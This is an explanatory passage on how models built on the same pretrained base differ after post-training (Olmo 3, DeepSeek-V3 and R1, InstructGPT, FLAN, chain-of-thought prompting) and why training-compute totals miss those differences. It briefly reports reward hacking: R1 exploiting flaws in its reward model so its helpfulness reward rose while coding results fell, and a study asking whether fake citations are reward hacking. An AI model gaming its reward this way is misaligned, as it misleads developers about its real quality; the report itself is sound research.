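# How far models built on the same pretrained base differ in capability, and what that means for training-compute metrics

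## What does it mean for two models to share a pretrained base?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developer builds it in two phases. In pretraining, which uses most of the computation, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, give the kind of answer people prefer, or reason at length before answering. A developer can post-train the same pretrained network, called the base model, in different ways, so several finished models may share one pretraining run.

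Researchers use training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), as a rough gauge of what a model can do. Some laws also impose duties on developers whose models' training compute passes a set threshold. Two models built on the same pretrained base have nearly the same FLOP count, so the count doesn't reflect any large difference in ability between them.

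### From raw text to a finished model

The Olmo 3 family is a good example because its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, published the data, code and intermediate models from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a model with 32 billion parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The model first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. At each position it predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. Then came a much shorter stage, called midtraining, on text richer in mathematics, code and questions with answers, followed by a stage on long documents. Both stages still train the model to predict the next token, so they count as part of pretraining, and the model that results is the base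 model.

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as in an exam paper. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good responses. When the prompts are instructions, the process is called instruction tuning.

In preference training, people or another model mark which of two answers is better, and training shifts the model towards the preferred answers. In the older form of the method, a separate reward model learns to imitate those judgements and then scores new answers. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a reward model.

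Reasoning training needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a coding task with test cases. The model writes a long chain of thought for each question, a checker grades the final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out one widely used algorithm for this. For each question the model writes a group of answers (16 in DeepSeek's runs), each answer *i* earns a reward *r_i*, and the algorithm computes an advantage:

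*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, without anyone having to write a reference solution. If all 16 attempts at a question succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing from them, so the Olmo team removed questions that its model already solved too often.

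After training, the weights no longer change, but the model uses compute for every token it generates. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens where an instruct model (one that answers directly) generates a few hundred. The training total does not include this run-time compute.

Pretraining has dominated that total because it processes so many tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the parameters times the tokens. For Olmo 3 32B that gives about 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and about 3 × 10^20 for instruction tuning on 1.7 billion tokens, some three thousand times less. For the previous generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the main pretraining stage used 90–95 per cent of the FLOP spent on the base model. Reasoning training has begun to weaken this pattern because the model has to write its own training material. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*,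 Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) that each stage of Olmo 3 32B consumed. The totals below are sums of their figures for the final runs and exclude the preceding experiments.

| Stage | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 3 Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (shared) | 1,050,287 | 1,050,287 |
| Midtraining and long documents (shared) | 52,555 | 52,555 |
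| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples (shared) | 18,070 | 18,070 |
| Instruction tuning | none | 647 |
| Preference training | 661 | 775 |
| Reinforcement learning | 95,900 | 5,706 |
| Total | 1,217,473 | 1,128,040 |

The reasoning model cost 8 per cent more than its sibling in total. The gap in FLOP was probably smaller still, because the processors that updated the weights during reinforcement learning were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for the model to generate its attempts.

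### Degrees of sharing

A same-base pair is two models post-trained differently from the same base model. Some pairs have much more in common than others.

In the cleanest case, the developer freezes a copy of the base and starts separate post-training runs from it. The best-known pair is DeepSeek-V3, an instruct model, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which were both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The two Olmo 3 models share slightly more than a base, because both went through fine-tuning on reasoning examples before their training diverged. A comparison between them therefore understates what post-training as a whole adds.

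A single set of weights can also behave like two models. The user's software turns DeepSeek-V3.1's thinking mode on or off by starting the answer with a marker that either opens or closes a reasoning passage. DeepSeek reports on the model's card that V3.1 solved 93.1 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with thinking on and 66.3 per cent with it off. Training compute is the same in both modes, so the gap arises in use, although post-training first had to teach the model both modes.

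A base sometimes receives more pretraining between one model and the next. DeepSeek built V3.1 on V3's base, but first trained that base on another 839 billion tokens of long documents, equal to about 6 per cent of the 14.8 trillion in the original run. The compute totals barely changed, so comparing V3 with V3.1 is a good way to test whether such totals track ability. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training well, because the base changed too.

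The boundary between pretraining and post-training is unclear even in principle. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into Olmo's midtraining data, so the base model had already been trained on some of what post-training usually supplies. The newsletter Interconnects, however, counts midtraining as post-training. Its article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that a second version of the small model OLMoE Instruct raised the average score from 35 to 48 "without touching the majority of pretraining", but some of that gain may have come from changes to the last part of what others would call pretraining.

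### How outsiders know

The evidence is strongest when a developer publishes the weights of both the base and the finished model, because anyone can then run the same tests on both and see what post-training changed. Readers still have to take the developer's word that one came from the other, but a false claim would be hard to sustain with both sets of weights public. Not every open developer releases the base. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a strong model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has no released base.

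Developers of closed models make weaker and usually vague statements about shared bases. Interconnects quotes Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, crediting post-training with most of the gains in Claude 3.6 and 3.7. This suggests that the versions share a base but does not confirm it, and other changes may account for the remaining gains. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* attributes the progress of the company's reasoning models to reinforcement learning with ten times more training compute and ten times more reasoning at run time. This indicates that post-training grew a great deal but does not establish which base o3 uses.

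When developers don't disclose which base a model uses, outsiders have to infer it. *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the AI Futures Project, relies on two clues. One is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no information about events. Pretraining sets this date, and post-training probably cannot change it. The other is the price per token, since larger models cost more to run. Larger models also tend to write more slowly, so speed is a similar clue. From these the group infers that OpenAI built o1 and the version of o3 it showed in December 2024 on GPT-4o, and the o3 it released in April 2025 on GPT-4.1. If so, the two versions of o3 do not share a base. The group calls this its best guess and also considers the possibility that the December o3 was built on the larger GPT-4.5.

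Price and training cutoff are both weak evidence of a shared base. GPT-4.5 cost about 15 times as much per output token as GPT-4o, but AI Futures Project infers from this that the model is only about five times larger, partly because it suspects an extra mark-up to discourage use. In the forum thread *What is o3's base model?*, one participant points out that o3-mini has the same late-2023 cutoff as GPT-4o and o1. Another replies that OpenAI's mini models may have their own base and data mix, which would make o3-mini's cutoff weak evidence about the full-sized o3. Two separate pretraining runs on similar data would also have the same cutoff. Claims that depend on a shared base therefore deserve less confidence for OpenAI's models than for DeepSeek's or Olmo's.

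### Why these pairs work as a natural experiment

Most comparisons between models vary the compute, data, architecture and year all at once. Even among base models alone, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that a base trained with more compute often scored below one trained with less. Two models built on the same base share their pretraining data, size, architecture and pretraining compute, so any difference between them must come from post-training or from how people run them.

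*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses this logic to test whether post-training makes models invent more references. Closed models are unsuitable for this test because users can access them only after post-training and have no earlier version to compare. The study therefore tests three open model families, two built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2, at four successive stages from the base to the final release.

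Post-training combines data, methods and human decisions, which developers tune towards particular goals. In any model family, comparing two models built on the same base therefore shows how much their capabilities differ after two particular post-training recipes, but not how capable the base could become with the best possible recipe.

### The tests that recur

Most evidence about same-base pairs comes from a small set of benchmarks, all of which give scores out of 100.

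- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, sets 30 problems a year for strong secondary-school students, each with a whole number as its answer.
- MATH collects competition problems at five levels of difficulty; developers often report a 500-problem subset, MATH-500.
- GPQA Diamond asks multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at doctoral level.
- MMLU-Pro asks multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects and is a harder successor to the older test MMLU.
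- SimpleQA asks short questions about obscure facts, normally without letting the model look anything up.
- IFEval checks whether a response obeys explicit demands about its form, such as a word limit.
- SWE-bench Verified presents real problems from open-source software projects, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

AIME has so few problems that a single one moves the score by more than three points. To get less noisy scores than a single attempt would give, DeepSeek had the model attempt each question *k* times, with *k* = 64 for AIME, and reported the average share of correct attempts, a measure called pass@1.

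### What spoils the comparison

A model's training FLOP can leave out compute that went into producing its training data. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, passes on some of the teacher's ability, but the teacher's FLOP aren't counted in the student's total. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours, on a different and slower kind of chip, to generate artificial training data. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this emitted 675 tonnes of CO2, against 647 tonnes for all the final training runs of the family. The table above includes none of this compute. Pretrained bases can also benefit from other models' outputs. DeepSeek did not deliberately use artificial data when it pretrained V3-Base, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

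Prompts matter most when one side of the comparison is a raw base. Evaluators usually show a base a few solved examples before the question, because it does not reliably follow instructions, but ask a finished model the question directly. Some skip the written answer and check which answer option the model gives the highest probability. *No Second Run* (2026) found that these protocols can give very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Solved examples consistently lowered R1's scores, so DeepSeek rewrote several tests to leave them out. Ettinger and colleagues warn that in some work on reinforcement learning, fixing the prompt template had raised scores more than the training had. Scores on software tests also depend on the program that lets the model edit files. DeepSeek used a public framework for R1 and an internal one for V3.1, so their SWE-bench Verified scores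 are hard to compare.

Differences in answer length make it hard to separate the effects of training from those of run-time compute. A reasoning model that beats its instruct sibling has usually also used many times more tokens per question, and score tables rarely include token counts. AI Futures Project estimates that the December 2024 version of o3 used about 100 times the run-time compute of the April 2025 version on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles.

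A model may also have seen the test questions before. DeepSeek removed any pretraining text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test item, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but admits that paraphrases slip through and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated. Two models built on the same base inherit the same leaked questions, but may not benefit from them equally. Ettinger and colleagues point to research in which, after test questions had leaked into midtraining data, reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards raised scores as much as training with correct ones. Post-training had apparently drawn out memorised answers, and the resulting gain in scores looks the same as one from better reasoning. When the Olmo 3 team ran its own experiments with reinforcement learning directly on the base model, it therefore filtered the training questions against all of the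 base's training data.

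## What did instruction tuning and prompting achieve without more pretraining?

In 2021 and 2022 researchers, most of them at Google and OpenAI, found that a pretrained base model could score far higher than its first tests had suggested, with almost no additional training compute. Some briefly trained the model on instructions, while others changed only the prompt. They usually compared their results with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had described in 2020.

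GPT-3's score on a test depended heavily on how testers prompted it. In a zero-shot test, the model sees only the question, perhaps with an instruction. In a few-shot test, it first sees several solved examples. GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot than few-shot on reading comprehension and question answering. A new method could therefore look very strong compared with GPT-3's zero-shot score but unremarkable compared with its few-shot score, and several of the best-known claims from these years are based on the zero-shot comparison.

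### Instruction tuning on academic tasks

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) instruction-tuned LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, to make FLAN. They sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve kinds of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turned its entries into plain-language instructions.

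The team wanted to know whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general, so they tested it only on kinds of task it had not been tuned on. This meant tuning a separate version of FLAN for each kind of task. For example, they tuned the version tested on inference only on other kinds of task. Tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining collection.

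FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10, even though FLAN's own prompt had no solved examples. Neither count isolates the effect of instruction tuning, because GPT-3 is a different base model trained on different data. Comparing FLAN with its own base model is better for this purpose, and FLAN beat it on most datasets. That comparison is also imperfect, because the base model could not follow natural instructions, so the team tested it with the prompts OpenAI had written for GPT-3.

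Written instructions were essential, because the model did much worse on unfamiliar tasks when the team tuned it on the same data without them. But instruction tuning helped little on tests that already resembled ordinary text prediction. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, many of which involve finishing a sentence.

At about the same time, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, used a similar method to train T0, a much smaller model with 11 billion parameters. Its base was a version of Google's T5 that had been trained to fill in gaps in a trillion tokens of text, then to predict the next token on another 100 billion. On 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of task it had not been tuned on, T0 matched or beat every version of GPT-3, the largest of which had 16 times as many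 parameters. T0 also beat its own base on all 11 datasets with identical prompts, so in this case the gain did come from the tuning.

The GPT-3 scores in this comparison were all zero-shot, and they were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. OpenAI had published results for only one prompt per dataset. Sanh and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-3 for one inference test, where guessing scores about 50 per cent. OpenAI's prompt scored 58.8 per cent, below the 63.5 that OpenAI had reported, and the other nine had a median of 53. T0 was less sensitive to wording, but its median score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short description, still rose from 34 to 58 per cent when the team removed the instructions from the prompts.

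Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's data, and separately did the same with T0's. On requests from OpenAI's customers, both tuned models beat plain GPT-3 but did only about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. The team attributes this to academic datasets favouring tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

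### Preferred answers and correct answers

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models by first fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with good responses, using about 40 contractors to write responses. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had learned from the contractors' rankings of several answers to the same prompt. In the released recipe, OpenAI also mixed in further training on pretraining text, because reinforcement learning alone had damaged some of the model's other skills.

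Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, but 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. The two models share a pretrained base, and the drop shows that part of the gap between them came from how people had prompted GPT-3.

In the paper's best-known result, raters favored InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters over GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They compared each model's answers with those of the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on the contractors' responses, and InstructGPT's answers won more of these comparisons.

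OpenAI reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, each equal to about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, or 0.13 per cent of that, and the final reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the kinds of request their customers made, human feedback had made the models more helpful, "more so than a 100x model size increase". Their comparison is an early, informal version of a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to rise to match a gain from post-training.

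The preference result looks solid. Contractors who had produced none of the training data ranked the models in much the same way. Most of the test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which could have favoured the new ones, but raters also preferred InstructGPT on prompts written for GPT-3. The automatic tests in the same paper show that raters' preferences are not a measure of accuracy. The table gives few-shot scores, which favour GPT-3 more than zero-shot scores do. DROP asks questions about a passage that often need counting or arithmetic, and SQuADv2 asks the model to find an answer in a passage or recognise that it isn't there.

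| Few-shot score | GPT-3 1.3B | InstructGPT 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| DROP | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |

Human feedback changed these scores by at most three points at either size, and sometimes lowered them. Increasing the model from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters raised them by 9 to 26 points. The small model that raters preferred to GPT-3 scored far below it on all three tests. At 175 billion parameters, human feedback sharply lowered some zero-shot scores, including DROP, which fell from 27.5 to 15.2.

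*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) found a similar pattern on a narrower task, rewriting a sentence to remove its offensive words. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored 38.5 per cent, and InstructGPT of the same size scored 35.6 per cent. At about 1.3 billion parameters, both scored below 3 per cent.

One of OpenAI's examples helps explain how both results can be true. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replies with more story requests, as if continuing a list of exercises, while InstructGPT writes the story. OpenAI chose the prompt to show this difference, but raters would prefer the story even if the two models had the same knowledge and reasoning ability. InstructGPT also made up information less often on customers' tasks where the answer had to stick to a supplied text, doing so 21 per cent of the time, against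 41 per cent for GPT-3.

### One set of weights, many scores

Prompting research compared a model with itself under different prompts. The main test was GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight solved problems before each question. In the standard few-shot prompt, each example had only its final answer. In their new method, chain-of-thought prompting, each example also had its working written out in sentences. This raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. The previous best, 55 per cent, had come from a GPT-3 model that its developers had fine-tuned for such problems and paired with a second model to check its answers.

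The team then tested which part of the prompt mattered, using LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model that scored 6.5 per cent with the standard prompt and 14.3 per cent with worked examples. Replacing the working with a row of dots, to test whether extra computation before the answer was enough, gave 6.4 per cent. Putting the working after the answer gave 6.1 per cent, which counts against the idea that the examples simply reminded the model of relevant knowledge. The steps had to have content and come before the answer to raise the score.

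Prompting can improve a model's reasoning even without worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave the model no examples and began its answer with "Let's think step by step". After the model wrote its reasoning, a second prompt asked for the final answer. This raised the GSM8K accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the InstructGPT series, from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent, and PaLM gained about as much. Because text-davinci-002 had already been instruction-tuned, the prompt drew out ability that post-training had left unused.

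A third method spends more compute at run time. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the model write many different chains of thought for the same question and then took the most common final answer. Wrong reasoning tends to scatter across different answers, while correct reasoning keeps arriving at the same one. Kojima and colleagues collected the GSM8K scores for PaLM under all of these methods:

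| Prompt given to PaLM 540B | GSM8K, per cent |
|---|---|
| Question only | 12.5 |
| Examples with answers only | 17.9 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 43.0 |
| Examples with worked steps | 56.9 |
| "Let's think step by step", with voting | 70.1 |
| Examples with worked steps, with voting | 74.4 |

Every row has the same training compute, yet the highest score is about six times the lowest. Part of the gain in the last two rows comes from run-time compute, because voting among many answers multiplies the tokens the model writes. The size of the gain again depends on the baseline. "Let's think step by step" scores 30 points higher than the bare question and 25 points higher than examples with answers only.

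An apparent gain from prompting sometimes comes entirely from a weak baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, Kojima and colleagues' trigger sentence for step-by-step reasoning appeared to raise text-davinci-002's score from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent. With a slightly different prompt for extracting the final answer, the model scored 54.3 per cent without the trigger sentence and 52.3 per cent with it. The apparent 42-point gain came from the wording of the request for an answer.

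The gains also depended on the task. PaLM scored 94.1 per cent on one-step arithmetic problems with or without worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the examples raised PaLM's score by less than two points and lowered GPT-3's by six.

The finding has mostly held up, but later work changed the method. Wei and colleagues had read 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers and judged nearly half of the reasoning chains almost correct, with only a small slip such as a calculator error or a missing step. *PAL* (2022) therefore had the model write its reasoning as a short program and left the calculation to a Python interpreter. Reasoning training has since taught models to work step by step by default. By 2025 some of the advice on prompts had reversed, because DeepSeek found that including solved examples lowered R1's scores.

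### The gains depended on size

Wei and colleagues ran the same two prompts on three sizes of PaLM, which allows a direct test of whether instruction tuning and prompting "rivaled scale".

| PaLM parameters | Answers only | Worked steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

With worked examples in its prompt, the 62-billion-parameter model beat a model nearly nine times its size whose prompt examples showed only answers. But the larger model gained almost twice as much from worked examples. Compared with the 62-billion-parameter model on the standard prompt, extra size alone added 8 points, worked examples alone added 20, and both together added 47. Size and prompting increased each other's effect on this test, so a better prompt made extra pretraining more valuable. At 8 billion parameters, worked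 examples did not help.

Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a gain at about 100 billion parameters. Their table does not quite fit this, since PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion, while LaMDA, at 68 billion, went only from 5.7 to 8.2. Parameter count can't explain why the same prompt helped two bases of about the same size so differently. The researchers warn that size often goes together with other factors, such as training compute.

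In the FLAN experiments, Wei and colleagues instruction-tuned base models of five sizes and found that those with 68 billion parameters or more improved on unfamiliar tasks, while those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. They suggested that learning some 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity. Sanh and colleagues, however, found gains at 11 billion parameters and even at 3 billion. They attributed the difference to their base model, T5, which was pretrained to fill in gaps in text, and to their more varied prompts. They did not test either explanation, but their result shows that FLAN's threshold does not hold for all models.

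Raters favoured the tuned model at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so there was no sign of a size threshold for human preference in the range OpenAI tested. A small model can learn to address the question asked even if it can't learn to answer hard questions correctly.

"Rivaled scale" is therefore fair for some comparisons but misleading as a general description. T0 matched GPT-3, a model 16 times its size, on most of its tests, but those tests were zero-shot, where GPT-3 was weak. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a model a hundred times its size, but it made up hardly any of that difference on the accuracy tests above. All these comparisons were between a small model with the new method and a large one without it. When both had the method, the larger one was clearly ahead on GSM8K and on OpenAI's three accuracy tests.

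### More training for a finished base

Two Google projects in 2022 trained a finished base model further on text. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) describes one of them, Minerva, a model pretrained on general text and then trained further on technical material. Minerva set new records on technical benchmarks without outside tools such as a calculator. It also solved nearly a third of more than 200 undergraduate problems in physics, chemistry, economics and other sciences.

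Minerva's extra training used far more text than instruction tuning. *PAL* reports that a PaLM-based Minerva model was trained on 164 billion tokens of mathematical content, more than 600 times what FLAN used in tuning. The most common remaining errors, according to *PAL*, were incorrect reasoning and incorrect calculation, so the extra training did not remove the weaknesses that prompting and outside tools were also meant to fix.

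Minerva, like DeepSeek-V3.1, is a borderline case of a shared base, because its extra training was more pretraining on a new selection of text. This changed the base itself, so the added tokens belong in Minerva's compute total. T0 has the same problem on a smaller scale, because T5 had trained on a further 100 billion tokens before Sanh and colleagues began training T0. They accounted for this by comparing T0 with the already extended T5.

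U-PaLM is PaLM trained a little further with UL2R, a method that mixes several kinds of exercise, including filling in missing stretches of text. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) reports that about 0.1 per cent more FLOP improved PaLM on commonsense questions, questions answered from memory, multilingual reasoning and MMLU, among other tests. It claims that at 540 billion parameters this saved 4.4 million hours on TPUv4, a Google training chip. That saving is the developers' estimate of the ordinary pretraining they would otherwise have needed, and it depends on how they expected PaLM's scores to rise with compute. The 0.1 per cent figure is firmer because it measures compute actually used.

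Comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM isolates the effect of instruction tuning, because Flan-PaLM is an instruction-tuned model that started from PaLM's weights. PaLM and U-PaLM are an almost ideal test of compute totals, since their totals barely differ and their abilities do, but U-PaLM had no instruction tuning. In the same year, in the work that also produced Flan-PaLM, Chung and colleagues combined U-PaLM's extra pretraining with instruction tuning. Testing only the combined model can't separate the effects of the two.

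## How far apart are DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1?

DeepSeek made V3 and R1 from the same base model and published the weights of all three. On the 2024 AIME, V3 solves 39 per cent of the problems and R1 solves 80 per cent. The two are only five points apart on a test of obscure facts, and V3 is slightly ahead on a test of following instructions about format. *DeepSeek-R1* puts R1's post-training, including its experimental forerunner R1-Zero, at 147,000 GPU-hours. That is about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reports for training V3, so total training compute hardly distinguishes the two models.

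### Three branches from one base

V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek made an instruct model, V3, and two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, from this base. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), V3 was released in December 2024 and both reasoning models in January 2025. DeepSeek had updated V3 and R1 by the end of May 2025.

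V3 had fairly conventional post-training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek fine-tuned the base on 1.5 million examples and then used reinforcement learning on prompts about coding, mathematics, writing, role-play and general questions. A program scored the answers it could check, and a reward model scored the rest. The post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours in total. V3 was therefore already trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, using the same algorithm as R1, but on a much smaller scale and with an effort to keep answers short.

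For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, reasoning that human-written solutions might limit the problem-solving methods the model could find.

DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages than R1-Zero. It first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which it calls cold-start data, and then ran reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to write a large set of solutions, kept the correct ones (rejection sampling), and fine-tuned V3-Base again on those solutions and other data. A second round of reinforcement learning produced R1. The cold-start examples began as R1-Zero's answers, but R1 doesn't descend from R1-Zero's weights.

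### How GRPO works

DeepSeek introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) in 2024 while training a model for mathematics. The advantage formula given earlier comes from this algorithm. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program scores them. R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and to putting the reasoning between the required markers. An answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average, in standard deviations. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how much one round can change a token's probability.

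Suppose the model writes only four answers to a question and gets one right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433.

| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 144 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If all four answers had the required format, the format reward would add the same amount to every row and cancel out. If three of the four answers were right, each right answer would have an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. In a full group of 16, a single right answer gets +3.87 and each of the 15 wrong ones gets −0.26, so a rare success has a larger advantage than a common one. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, credits this normalisation with keeping the training signal reliable even when rewards are sparse.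 When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, the standard deviation is zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

GRPO scores an answer only relative to other answers to the same question. Developers therefore often run it with far more answers per question than other methods use, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

How far a round can push a token depends on a ratio that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines for each token. It is the probability that the model now gives the token, divided by the probability it gave the token when it wrote the answer. Call this *ρ*. It starts at 1 and drifts, because DeepSeek collected 8,192 answers at a time and made 16 successive updates from them. Training tries to increase this quantity, averaged over the answers:

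min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*) − *βD*

*A* is the answer's advantage, and the clip function replaces any *ρ* outside the stated range with the nearest end. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. *β* was only 0.001.

If a token in the correct answer above has gone from a probability of 10 per cent to 15 per cent, its *ρ* is 1.5 and the first term is 1.5 × 1.73 = 2.60. With an *ε* of 0.2, the term would have stopped growing at a *ρ* of 1.2, when the token's probability reached 12 per cent, and this answer would have pushed it no higher in this round. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set *ε* to 10, which put the limit at a *ρ* of 11. Only tokens that started below about 9 per cent can reach that limit. DeepSeek reports that a lower value cut off the training signal for many tokens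 and made the model worse, while a higher one could make training unstable.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it also reinforces wrong steps in an answer that ends correctly. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) tries to be more precise by training a second network to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. DeepSeek argues that this prediction is very hard for long reasoning, because the model may later revise what it has written, and that the second network is usually about as large as the model being trained. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH with a smaller coding model, PPO nearly matched GRPO's score after careful tuning. GRPO's benefit in that test was that it needed less computation and tuning.

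### Reinforcement learning alone

During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent, which is about double V3's score. DeepSeek showed the model no worked solutions. The training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in all.

The starting score of 15.6 is the closest thing to an AIME result for V3-Base that DeepSeek reports. It may understate the base model's ability, because the prompt contained only the question in a short template, with no solved examples, and base models often do poorly with that format. Some of the early rise could therefore come from the model learning how to respond to the template.

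Most of the improvement was on hard problems. R1-Zero soon reached 90 to 95 per cent accuracy on the three easiest levels of MATH and stayed there. On the hardest level, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent over the whole training run.

R1-Zero's answers also became much longer during training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent until about step 4,000 and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and answer length and performance jumped. So part of R1-Zero's gain depends on using more run-time compute on each question.

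R1-Zero was a poor assistant outside the kinds of task it practised. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. It scored 46.6 on IFEval, below V3-Base's 58.6. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages, it scored 12.2, while V3 scored 49.6.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek designed R1's longer recipe to make the reasoning readable and the model useful for ordinary requests. To build the cold-start data, it collected R1-Zero's answers to thousands of problems, kept those that were correct and readable, and had V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. Human annotators edited some examples and checked the rest. In the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding scores and left mathematics scores about the same.

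The second fine-tuning set had about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems with correct solutions, most of them written by the model from the first round of reinforcement learning. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400. It limited their use because the model began to exploit flaws in the reward model. In one run the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's Codeforces results fell.

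DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. In the table below, CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for secondary schools, and Codeforces is a programming contest site that gives competitors chess-style ratings. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another language model to judge which of two answers is better, and adjusts for length.

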